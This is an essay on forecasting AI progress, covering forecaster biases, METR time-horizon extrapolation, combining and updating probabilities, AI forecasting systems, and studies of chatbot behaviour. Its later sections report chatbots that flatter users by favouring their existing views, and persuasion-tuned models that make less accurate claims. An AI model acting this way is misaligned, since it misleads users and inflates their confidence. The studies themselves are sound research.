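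*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) found this bias in real data, using 435,259 forecasts of 2,018 events on Metaculus. Only 35 of the events had settled before a scheduled date that was still in the future, but including them raised the measured frequency of events by about 1.5 percentage points. The bias hardly affects forecasts for the end of 2026, which is a few weeks away, but is a reason to give less weight to Todd's longer-range examples.

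Combining questions of different kinds can also hide errors that cancel out. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 settled questions from a set that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. Overall, the forecasts did not lean towards fast or slow progress. But when he separated the questions by type, he found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Their forecasts of economic indicators were slightly too high, though chance could explain that.

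Prieto doubted that all the measures were relevant. The computing questions, for example, were partly about supercomputers that scientists seldom use for AI. But the forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks years before the latest surge in AI, so the error isn't limited to one generation of models.

### Are AI questions an exception?

Forecasting platforms have an excellent record outside AI. In October 2026, PNAS published a study in which a team under Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University analyzed 1,014,122 settled forecasts. The forecasts covered ten years and 12 subjects and came from four platforms, some of which let people bet real money. *The knowability of the future*, an earlier version of the paper, reported that events given a probability of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time. Forecasts were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a question's life,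 when people still knew little. The economist Tabarrok said in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026) that the result didn't surprise him.

Forecasts can be well calibrated on average but poor on a particular subject. If 5% of forecasts were ten percentage points too low and the rest were perfect, the average error would be only half a point. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of two American exchanges, found that combining subjects hides the main source of differences in calibration. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that in Gilead's data, the platforms' forecasts were too high for events involving war, international relations and technology, and too low for events involving elections.

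Technology is a broad category, which may explain why the PNAS result for technology seems to contradict the record on AI. The same people can expect too much of one technology and too little of another, as they did in the 2022 tournament. Asking whether a company will launch a product by June is also very different from asking how high the best benchmark score will be. A reader who applied the PNAS result to benchmark forecasts would probably correct them in the wrong direction.

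Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", where methods that work well elsewhere seem to fail. He notes that the best forecasters, who now include AI systems, have underestimated AI's progress every year. If he is right, a forecaster's record in geopolitics counts for much less on questions about AI, and readers should expect faster progress than forecasters predict.

Alexander reports that some experts don't think there is a problem. Good forecasters using a sound method will still sometimes miss, and if many questions depend on the same cause, they will miss on all of them together. In 2022, superforecasters gave the eventual results on four AI questions probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the questions had been unrelated, the chance of all four results would have been about 1 in 32,000, too unlikely to blame on bad luck. But rapid improvement in language models lay behind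 all four. If the least likely result never happened without the other three, the chance of all four would be 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. Someone who forecasts dozens of technologies should expect a surprise like that now and then.

This is a good defence of the 2022 forecasts but a weaker one of later forecasts. People who answered in 2025 and 2026 had seen the earlier misses and could have adjusted, yet many still expected slower progress than occurred. The errors run from the Metaculus questions of 2019 to the summer of 2026. Because they share one underlying cause, they amount to far fewer independent mistakes than their number suggests, but repeating an error after seeing it is evidence of a fault in the method.

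Todd says that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued. He had also misjudged what steady progress looks like on a benchmark, where a score can keep doubling rather than rise by a fixed number of points. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months and keeps doubling at that rate, it will reach 64% in two more years, while adding two points every six months would bring it only to 12%. Doubling can't continue for long after that, since no score can exceed 100%. Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

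Habits that help forecasters in other fields probably made this worse. In politics, things usually stay as they are, and many past elections and wars supply a base rate, so someone who discounts dramatic claims will usually be right. The same habit leads to bad forecasts when a quantity is doubling every few months. The AI Digest's forecasters, who followed AI closely and often extended its recent trends, were much more accurate on benchmarks, which suggests that AI progress can be forecast. They were only looking a year ahead, though, so the comparison with the 2022 tournament isn't entirely fair.

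### How far to correct a forecast

The case for correcting forecasts is strongest for capability tests. If superforecasters, the public or AI researchers in general give a date for a benchmark score or a technical feat, a reader should usually expect it somewhat sooner. No fixed correction fits every case. AI reached 94% on FrontierMath more than three years before Todd expected it to reach 97%, but progress on SWE-Bench Verified was slower than the AI Digest's forecasters predicted. Todd found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, so a reader should usually expect results a little later than they predict.

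Before moving a forecast earlier to correct for past errors, a reader should check whether the forecasters have already done so, because correcting it again may make it too early. In 2022, superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did, but by spring 2026 they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts did.

Forecasts of social effects need a much smaller correction, and its size depends on what they measure. Forecasters underestimated AI revenue and, slightly, the use of AI at work. Both measure how much people use AI, and both can grow very fast without much visible change in the wider economy. Even $100 billion a year in revenue is only about a thousandth of the world's output. For GDP, employment, politics and public opinion, the record so far gives no reason to assume that forecasters have been too cautious. These are hard to predict in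 any case. When The Forecasting Collaborative asked teams of social scientists to forecast trends such as racial bias month by month, the teams were on average no more accurate than simple statistical models or a sample of the public. Teams with expertise in the trend they were forecasting did better.

The record of past forecasts is not direct evidence of how dangerous AI is. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on near-term events and their views on long-term risks were all close to zero. Among the AI Digest's forecasters, too, those who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later. So although superforecasters underestimated AI's abilities, it doesn't follow that their low estimates of the risk of extinction are also too low.

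A low estimate of the risk doesn't have to depend on slow progress. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration expected very capable AI by 2100 but doubted that it would kill everyone, and benchmark scores can't show whether they were right. But anyone whose low estimate depends on AI improving slowly has good reason to raise it. The tournament's next large group of questions, due in 2030, will show whether people whose forecasts were accurate over eight years view the danger differently from the rest.

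## Setting a probability and revising it

Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI's abilities, but a reader can't tell from this alone what probability to give a particular event. One such event would be an AI completing software tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, with 80% success, by the end of 2027. In METR's terms, the AI's 80% time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time) would have reached 40 hours.

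A forecaster needs to decide how the question will be settled before giving it a probability. Suppose the answer is yes if METR's central estimate of the horizon is at least 40 hours for some model released by 31 December 2027. METR publishes horizons only for public models and skips some releases, so the answer could be no even if a company had a private model that reached 40 hours. Someone who wants to know whether any model has the ability, released or not, would need a different rule and should probably give a somewhat higher probability.

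### Step 1: Start from the trend

In May 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 3.1 hours. Reaching 40 hours would take a 12.9-fold increase, or 3.7 doublings. That would take about 15 months (until August 2027) if the horizon doubles every four months, or about 26 months (until July 2028) if it doubles every seven. Both rates have some support. In its January reanalysis, METR (2026) found a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole record and about 131 days since 2023.

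METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, gives a newer starting point. The reported work week corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 7.2 hours, if it is a 50% figure and GPT-5's curve still applies. Reaching 40 hours from there takes 2.5 doublings:

- at the reported pace of 3.6 months each, about 9 months, or August 2027
- at four months each, about 10 months, or September 2027
- at seven months each, about 17 months, or April 2028

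The answer is yes if the horizon doubles at least every 5.4 months. (METR's chart dates models by their release, and GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so these dates may be up to two months too late.)

The sums count doublings because the horizon has grown by a roughly constant proportion, not by a constant number of hours. METR found that steady doubling fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than either a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. On a measure like this, going from 2% to 4% is as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, because each is one doubling and takes about as long. Someone who counts percentage points will dismiss the first rise as trivial and then be surprised by the second.

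Ratios misstate progress when the scale doesn't put "no effect" at zero. In the Anthropic staff surveys that Lifland and colleagues used in August, the speed-up from AI seems to have roughly tripled in seven months, from 1.25 to 4 times. But a speed-up of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the forecasters subtract 1 before measuring growth. The help then rises twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubles about every two months instead of every four.

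Scores with a maximum cause a different problem, since a score of 60% can't double. For these scores, counting doublings of the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) works better. One doubling takes a score from 2% to about 4%, from 50% to 67%, or from 80% to 89%.

The unequal steps that Fithian found on METR's chart come mainly from tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, which barely get more difficult for AI as they get longer. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily each time task length doubles. This makes the step from 7 to 40 hours safer to extrapolate than the early part of the chart, as long as the pattern holds for very long tasks. METR's previous set of tasks had too few long ones to check this. Metavert notes that only 5 of the 228 took people 16 hours or more.

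Earlier periods give a base rate for the pace. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives the doubling times in the first three rows of this table. The last column starts from 7.2 hours in November 2026 and applies each pace until the end of 2027.

| Period | Doubling time | 80% horizon at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run record, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 28 hours |
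| 2024 | 185 days | 33 hours |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 58 hours |
| METR's November 2026 figure | About 110 days | 94 hours |

Using only the last row because it is the most recent is risky, as the same post illustrates. Its author had seen fairly compelling arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast, perhaps reaching an eight-hour horizon at 50% success by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

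The starting value is as uncertain as the pace. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise METR's horizons by 28–47%. But a comment on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* points out that the 50% and 80% horizons used to rise together and have recently diverged, which may mean that the latest 50% figures, including the 7.2 hours, are too high.

A reader can turn all this into a probability by putting weights on the possibilities. Suppose the true starting value has a 50% chance of being about 7.2 hours, a 25% chance of being half that and a 25% chance of being double. Give the November pace 30%, the 2025 pace 40% and the two slower paces 30% between them. From half the starting value, only the November pace reaches 40 hours in time. From 7.2 hours, the two faster paces do, and from double that, all four do. The chance of a yes is therefore

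0.25 × 30% + 0.5 × 70% + 0.25 × 100% = 67.5%

or about 68%. The weights are a matter of judgment, but they are now written down, so anyone who disagrees can change one and see what happens. Raising the November pace from 30% to 50%, at the expense of the slower ones, gives 82.5%.

### Step 2: Combine it with other forecasts

Suppose two other people answer the same question. One expects the long-run pace to return and says 30%. The other accepts the AI Futures Project's November view that AI will probably outdo the best human AI researchers during 2027, and says 95%. Together with the 68% from the trend, this gives three forecasts to combine.

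The obvious method, averaging the probabilities, gives 64%. The alternative is to average the odds by multiplying them together and, for three forecasts, taking the cube root. The odds are 0.43, 2.1 and 19. Their product is 17.3, and the cube root gives odds of 2.59 to 1, or a probability of 72%.

The odds method gives more weight to confident forecasts. If the 95% forecast had been 99.9%, the average of the probabilities would have risen only from 64% to 66%, but the odds method's result would have risen from 72% to 91%. That extra weight is sensible if the confident person knows something, but dangerous if they are reckless. A single forecast of 0% or 100% breaks the method, because no number of other forecasts can then change the result.

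The main attraction of averaging odds is that people get the same answer whether they revise their forecasts for shared evidence before or after combining them. Suppose everyone learns something that should double the odds of a yes. Averaging the odds gives 84% either way. Averaging the probabilities gives 75% if people revise first and 78% if they combine first.

Averaging probabilities is correct, however, when the forecasts come from rival theories and exactly one of them must be true. The sum in step 1 averaged probabilities across the possible paces because the horizon will grow at only one of them. Averaging odds is better suited to forecasts from several people who have each judged the whole question with somewhat different information. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014), Ville Satopää and colleagues tested a version of this method on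 more than 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical events, and it beat several common methods. Their version also pushes the result further from 50%, on the assumption that each forecaster has only part of the evidence. That step is hard to justify for AI timelines, where many forecasters rely on the same few METR reports.

Equal weights are a good default, and changing them often matters less than people expect. Giving the trend half the total weight in this example moves the average of the odds only from 72% to 71%. Unequal weights matter more when one forecast is out of date. A reader in December should give almost no weight on this question to the spring forecast by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, however good the panel is, because the record doubled before that survey closed. The experts expected even eight-hour tasks only in 2030, which would make 40 hours by the end of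 2027 very unlikely. Unequal weights also make sense when forecasters' track records differ or one forecaster has copied another.

### Step 3: Set the width

A yes-or-no probability depends on a range of possible outcomes, and people usually make that range too narrow. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who argues for wide error bars on the future of language models, asked readers of his website to give 90% intervals for questions about AI, meaning ranges they thought had a 90% chance of containing the answer. About nine in ten of a calibrated person's intervals should contain the answer. A few misses are weak evidence of poor calibration, because a perfectly calibrated person who gives ten intervals will still miss three or more about 7% of the time.

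Intervals for a quantity that doubles should also be set in ratios. In January 2026, Cotra forecast METR's 50% horizon for the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance each of less than about 15 hours and more than about 40. Both limits are a factor of about 1.6 from the median. If her uncertainty was bell-shaped on a ratio scale, her 90% interval would have been about 9 to 63 hours. By March she thought the forecast was much too conservative, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. November's work week is close to her upper limit, and a calibrated forecaster should expect results at least that high one time in five, so the width of her interval was reasonable even though her median was low.

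The AI Futures Project missed more clearly on November's 1.7-fold speed-up, to which even its most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance. Lifland and colleagues took the miss as a sign that something in the model was wrong. A forecaster who publishes dozens of such probabilities will occasionally see a 4% event, but this was a central output of the model, forecast only three months ahead.

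Someone with a record of past intervals can calculate how much to widen future ones. If their 90% intervals have contained only 60% of the answers, and their errors roughly follow a bell curve, the intervals should be about twice as wide (1.645 / 0.842, from the standard table for a bell curve). For a quantity measured in ratios, doubling the width means squaring the factor, so "within a factor of two" becomes "within a factor of four". If nearly all the misses are on the same side, the intervals are off-centre and need shifting more than widening.

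Someone without a record can ask what the range leaves out. The weights in step 1 imply a median of about 55 hours at the end of 2027 and a 90% interval of about 18 to 165 hours, a factor of three either way. They assume that one of four past paces will continue, and they leave out a pause in development, a new training method, and the chance that the starting value is off by more than a factor of two. Naam used Epoch AI's index of benchmarks to calculate a horizon of 26.7 hours for the start of September, nearly four times the 7.2 hours used here.

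People also forget that reactions to a trend can change it. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a forum post, gives the example of forecasters who projected Covid infections without considering that people would stay at home once hospitals filled up. It suggests checking whether a forecast describes a believable world. It is not very believable that AI would be doing week-long software jobs while governments, customers and AI companies all behaved as they do now. Their reactions could slow progress through regulation or speed it up through investment, which is a reason to widen the range on both sides.

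If the reader widens the range to a factor of five either side of the median, it runs from 11 to 275 hours. The median is still 55 hours, but the chance of reaching 40 hours falls from 68% to 63%. Widening a range around the same median always moves the probability towards 50%, so people who underestimate their uncertainty give overconfident answers to yes-or-no questions. With 63% in place of the trend's 68%, the two ways of combining the three forecasts give 63% and 71%. A reader who also allows for a deliberate slowdown might settle on 65%.

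### Step 4: Revise it when evidence arrives

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move a probability. In its simplest form, it multiplies the odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if yes) / (chance of this evidence if no)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Evidence that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false has a ratio of 1 and should not change the probability, however striking it is.

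On 9 November, METR (2026) published its early assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it considered a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. This makes a yes more likely. Suppose the reader thinks there was a 75% chance of seeing such a step this autumn if the horizon is on its way to 40 hours by the end of 2027, and a 50% chance if it isn't. The ratio of these chances is 1.5, and multiplying odds of 65 to 35, or 1.86, by 1.5 gives 2.79, which is a probability of 74%. The ratio is modest because AI companies regularly release better models whether progress is fast or slow. METR's later estimate of a work week may already include some of the same gains, so updating fully on both would risk counting them twice.

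Hong's finding that no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee counts against a yes, but only slightly. Most of Epoch's tasks differ from METR's, and AI could easily fail them in late 2026 and still reach 40 hours on well-defined software tasks a year later. Suppose the reader gives this result a 95% chance if the answer will be no and an 85% chance if it will be yes. The ratio is then 0.89, which lowers the odds to 2.49 and the probability to 71%.

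The same evidence can have different likelihood ratios for different questions. After METR reported in November on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Davidson (*Updates from METR report*, 2026) moved strongly towards expecting full automation of AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting progress to keep accelerating afterwards. A reader who just becomes "more worried about AI" after such a report misses this distinction.

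If seeing a piece of evidence would raise a probability, then not seeing it must lower that probability. In April, the AI Futures Project gave a little weight to the fact that some researchers at AI companies expected automated research soon. It defended this by pointing out that if nobody at the companies had expected automated coding by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it would happen by then.

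The averaging rule for cruxes applies here too, so people should never expect their estimate to rise or fall on average. Suppose METR publishes a new figure next spring, and the reader counts anything under 10 hours as slow. The reader gives a slow figure a 15% chance if the answer will be yes and a 50% chance if it will be no.

| Spring result | Chance of it | Probability of a yes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
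| Slow | 25% | 43% |
| Not slow | 75% | 81% |

The average of 43% and 81%, weighted by their chances, is 71%, which is what the reader believes now. Someone who says "I'm at 71%, but I'm sure I'll be at 85% by the summer" is contradicting themselves. If they expect the coming evidence to justify 85%, they already have a reason to believe 85%. Likewise, a reader who expects the general tendency to underestimate AI to continue should raise their number now, until they expect no further rise on average.

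Someone can consistently expect their estimate to rise, as long as the less likely fall would be large enough to balance the rise. For example, someone at 90% might see a 95% chance of moving to 92% and a 5% chance of dropping to 52%. The average of those two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is still 90%.

Forecasters who publish AGI timelines have revised them in both directions. In 2023 and 2024, most of those who published more than one date moved their dates earlier. In 2025 most moved them later, and in the first months of 2026 most moved them earlier again. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, both moved their median dates for AGI later and then earlier.

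Forecasters who expect their dates to keep slipping should move them later at once, so the lengthening of timelines in 2025 was not a good reason to expect more of it. The direction reversed within three months. One reason the AI Futures Project gave was that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time of METR's horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him.

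A long run of revisions in one direction is therefore more suspicious than revisions that go back and forth, which are no sign of bad forecasting. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland's recorded median moved four times, each time to an earlier date. If each direction had been equally likely, four moves the same way would happen one time in eight, so this is only weak evidence that he was revising too slowly. Median dates are also harder to judge this way, because the averaging rule is exact only for the probability of a fixed event. A forecast like "40% chance of AGI by the end of 2030" is easier to check for drift than "my median is 2032".

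### Step 5: Keep score

Without a written record, people remember having been more right than they were. A useful log entry has the date, the exact question and how it will be settled, the probability, the two or three main reasons, and what would change the probability. Cotra's January forecast is a good example. She recorded her median and range, and explained that the old trend implied a little under 20 hours, which she had raised to 24 in case the recent pace was faster. Because she had written this down, she could see which part of her reasoning had failed when the new model arrived.

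It helps to log the trend's number next to the final one, here 68% and 71%. If the answer turns out to be yes, their Brier scores (lower is better) are 0.10 and 0.08, and if it is no, they are 0.46 and 0.50. One question can't show which method is better, but after 30 or 40, the comparison shows whether combining and revising improves on simply extending the trend, which the typical participant in the 2022 tournament failed to beat. Most of those questions should be due within a few months, such as whether a stated model will pass a stated score by March, because forecasts for 2030 can't be scored until then.

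Practice with feedback improves calibration. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had people make 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions and gave them detailed feedback after each session. Participants improved considerably, and nearly all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had a similar result. Someone learning the skill can therefore expect most of the benefit from an evening or two of practice.

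In the same experiments, the improvement carried over only modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Welton Chang and colleagues later examined a setting closer to real forecasting in *Developing expert political judgment* (2016). In four years of geopolitical tournaments, with questions on many countries and topics, some forecasters received less than an hour of training in probability and common errors. Their Brier scores were 6–11% better than those of untrained forecasters, a good result for so little training.

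AI is a harder case, and even the superforecasters of 2022, who were among the best-calibrated people available, badly underestimated its progress. Calibration training seems to teach people what 70% confidence feels like and to stop them saying 99% when they mean 85%, but it doesn't teach them whether a quantity is doubling every four months or every seven. A reader who has practised on trivia questions will probably need separate practice on AI.

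### The choice that matters most

All five steps refined a number that depended mainly on one early decision to compare the future with METR's record on METR's kind of task. Every base rate requires choosing a comparison class, the set of past cases a forecaster treats as similar, and often several classes seem reasonable.

For AI doing software work, the main alternative is its performance on the work companies actually give it. At the start of September, Naam's benchmark horizon was 26.7 hours, while the internal horizon at 80% success was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark horizon was therefore 133 times as long as OpenAI's and 177 times as long as Google's.

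| Comparison class | 80% horizon, autumn 2026 | Doublings to 40 hours | Doubling time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks, from Epoch's index | 26.7 hours | 0.6 | 27 months |
| METR's tasks, from November's work week | About 7.2 hours | 2.5 | 5.4 months |
| OpenAI's own research work | About 12 minutes | 7.6 | 2.1 months |
| Google's own research work | About 9 minutes | 8.1 | 2.0 months |

A yes is almost certain on the first row. On the last two, a yes would require faster growth than METR has measured in any period, and Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmarks between June and October. That internal horizon would reach 40 hours in December 2028 if it doubled every 3.6 months, or in January 2031 if it doubled every 210 days, the long-run pace. A reader who used this class would put the chance by the end of 2027 at perhaps 2%, rather than 71%.

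The low figures also have a weakness, since a real workload may include impossible tasks. If more than a fifth of the tasks are impossible, no AI could reach 80% success. Workloads also change as AI improves, since people hand over harder tasks once AI can do the easy ones. A horizon measured on such work could therefore stay short while AI got much better.

The right class depends on what the reader wants to know, so more calculation won't identify it. This question will be settled by METR's estimate, so 71% is the number to log and score. A firm that can write precise specifications and automatic tests for its software should also plan around a figure near 71%. Someone wondering whether AI will be able to take over a week of their own work, with its half-explained requests and changing priorities, should be much closer to 2%, and the 37% midpoint would be wrong for both them and the firm.

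## Using AI systems to help judge AI

An AI system can now do much of the work of estimating a probability, such as finding base rates and reading the latest reports, and give a number within minutes. The number is often good, but the reader is then relying on a product of the industry they are trying to judge, and chatbots tend to favour views the user already seems to hold.

### How an AI forecaster works

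An AI forecaster is usually a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that takes it through a research routine. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the routine of one leading system from the company Cassi AI. The program splits the question into smaller ones, writes search queries, fetches current documents and discards irrelevant or old ones. Several models then each make a forecast, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

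*AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis from the forecasting site Metaculus, finds that the choice of model matters most, but that a good program around it helps about as much as nine months of progress in the models. In one contest, the winning systems called a model about 28 times per question and the others about 7 times. Most winners averaged or otherwise combined several forecasts. Some developers also correct the result for past over- or underconfidence. The simplest correction raises the odds to a fixed power. For example, a power of 1.5 turns a forecast of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) into 89% (odds of 8 to 1).

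Alexander tried such a system for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He asked FutureSearch's forecaster how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a 7% chance, with 212 sources. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. The agreement is encouraging, though nobody can score the answers until 2040.

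Ordinary chatbots forecast less well than the specialised systems, but in November Alexander put them only about six months behind. He suggests telling the chatbot to think like a superforecaster, rewrite a vague question precisely, and check the new wording with the user before answering.

### How accurate they are

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which gives AI systems 500 new questions every two weeks. Half come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction sites where people bet on or forecast events. The score is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), adjusted for how hard the questions were. Always answering 50% scores about 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. In October, Harford reported scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best AI forecasters, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for chatbots with no special tuning. Even the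 highest of these, equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.097, is closer on this scale to the score for always answering 50% than to the score for perfect foresight.

The institute had concluded in July that several AI systems were probably as accurate as superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, about 41% of the time.

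Metaculus runs a more direct contest, in which ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. A negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bots' average score per question against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
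| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer gap was far from statistically significant, since two equally good teams would differ by at least that much 93.5% of the time. That doesn't prove the teams were equal, but the 95% confidence interval for the spring, −4.87 to 2.37 in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, rules out a gap like those of 2025. The best people still have an edge over any single bot, since four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so it is better to average forecasts from a few good bots than from all of them.

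Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would be unable to do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events. Parity between bots and trained people is consistent with that prediction. A clear lead for the bots over the next year or two would count against it, and against their wider view that human performance is already near the limit in such fields.

### What Good Judgment objects to

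Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the comparison, but its objections are specific enough to check. Its *Not So Fast* points out that ForecastBench's superforecasters gave their answers once, in July 2024. They worked largely alone, although they normally forecast in teams and revise as news arrives. The AI systems are answering different questions two years later, and the Forecasting Research Institute itself says that its statistical method for comparing results across the two sets grows less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

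Early results can also mislead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary table in March 2026, but three had fallen behind by April as more questions settled. Many systems enter every fortnight, so some will score above the superforecasters by luck.

Good Judgment's most important objection is that AI systems may be copying the crowd's forecasts. For questions from prediction sites, ForecastBench normally supplies the market price (the crowd's probability) from ten days before the forecasts are due. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked 527 sets of forecasts and found that 442 were significantly worse than the supplied price. None was demonstrably better after he corrected for running so many tests.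 Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who also saw the prices, came closest to beating them.

Dominus also compared ForecastBench's own basic models with and without the market price. Without it, they scored 51.5 on these questions, hardly better than always answering 50%. With it, they scored 68.1, but repeating the price would have scored 70.9. Those models had no access to news, so a system that can search should do better. But many questions about AI have no market price, and an AI forecaster's answers to them probably deserve less trust than its overall score suggests.

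The Metaculus contest avoids the problem of an outdated human score. Good Judgment cited it as evidence that professionals win by a large margin, which was true up to mid-2025 but not in 2026. But the contest's questions settle within months, so it can't show how well bots forecast the next decade.

### Weak spots on questions about AI

Many questions about AI are conditional, meaning they begin with "if". About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Alexander reports that specialists expect the systems to improve gradually but still rank them below the top superforecasters on these questions.

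Even a correct answer to a conditional question can mislead a reader who wants to know what causes what. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out dangerous or fairly safe, and that a strict law would halve the risk of disaster either way:

| | Chance of a strict law | Risk with the law | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| AI is fairly safe | 20% | 1% | 2% |

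Among the cases with a law, the risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1%, or 8.2%. Among those without one, it is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2%, or 5.6%. A perfect forecaster would therefore report a higher risk if the law passes, because governments mostly pass it when AI looks dangerous. Someone deciding whether to support the law needs to know how it would change the risk if everything else stayed the same. FutureSearch now offers forecasts of this kind, but they are hard to score because nobody sees what would have happened under the other choice. The Forecasting Research Institute is experimenting with a computer strategy game that researchers can replay from the same point with one thing changed.

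Long-range forecasts are almost as hard to check. Alexander asked two systems how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow AI down, with technical checks on data centres. Their estimates were 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, who supports such a treaty, rejected the estimates because he thought these systems weren't good at this kind of question. He admitted that it looked bad to do this the first time their answers conflicted with his worldview. His reason may be sound, but it is safer to decide whether a system suits a question before seeing its answer.

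Like human forecasters, AI forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would progress, including on the Millennium Prize Problems, so their forecasts of AI's abilities also need correcting toward faster progress.

### Agreeable chatbots

Most people will use a chatbot more as a tutor than as a forecaster. Chatbots are well suited to explaining what a confidence interval is or how two definitions of AGI differ, because the reader can check the explanation against the original. Readers can also use them to get arguments against their own views, although chatbots tend to support the user's view by default.

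In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) measured that tendency with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as investing money and forecasting share prices. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that didn't. Its advice still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed expected it to drive them further apart. On tasks with a right answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant to about the 55th percentile. People also became more confident, including on tasks with no right answer.

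Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, found a much worse result. Their 557 participants tried to find the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, which was that all three were even. After each guess, a chatbot supplied another example. Someone who guessed "rising by two" might see 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the true rule. Of those using an ordinary chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw examples chosen without regard to their guesses. The ordinary chatbot raised people's confidence about as much as one told to confirm their guesses.

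Batista and Griffiths show that this can happen even to a perfectly logical user who doesn't know that the examples are slanted. Suppose a reader starts out 50% confident in a claim and treats each good argument for it as twice as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. Three such arguments raise the odds to 8 to 1, or 89%. But if the chatbot would have found three good arguments for whichever side the reader seemed to favour, they are no evidence for the claim, and the reader should still be at 50%.

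The two experiments probably had different results because the chatbots contributed different things. Conlon and Schwardmann found that users who leaned in opposite directions moved closer together when the chatbot gave more facts and a larger share of opposing arguments. In the number game, users mainly got more examples that fitted their guess. Readers should therefore ask for facts and objections rather than examples of what they already believe. The right kind of help can make a substantial difference. In a forecasting experiment cited in the Metaculus synthesis, 991 people became 24–28% more accurate with an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, a model that is now very old.

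Users can't rely on noticing flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies in which 1,604 people used a model to consider personal conflicts. The model either took the user's side or didn't. Those with the agreeable model became surer that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person, yet they rated the model as less biased.

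### Persuasive chatbots

Chatbots can also change people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Special training increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%, largely because the models packed in more information. Methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so it is worth checking a few of the claims in a reply that contains many.

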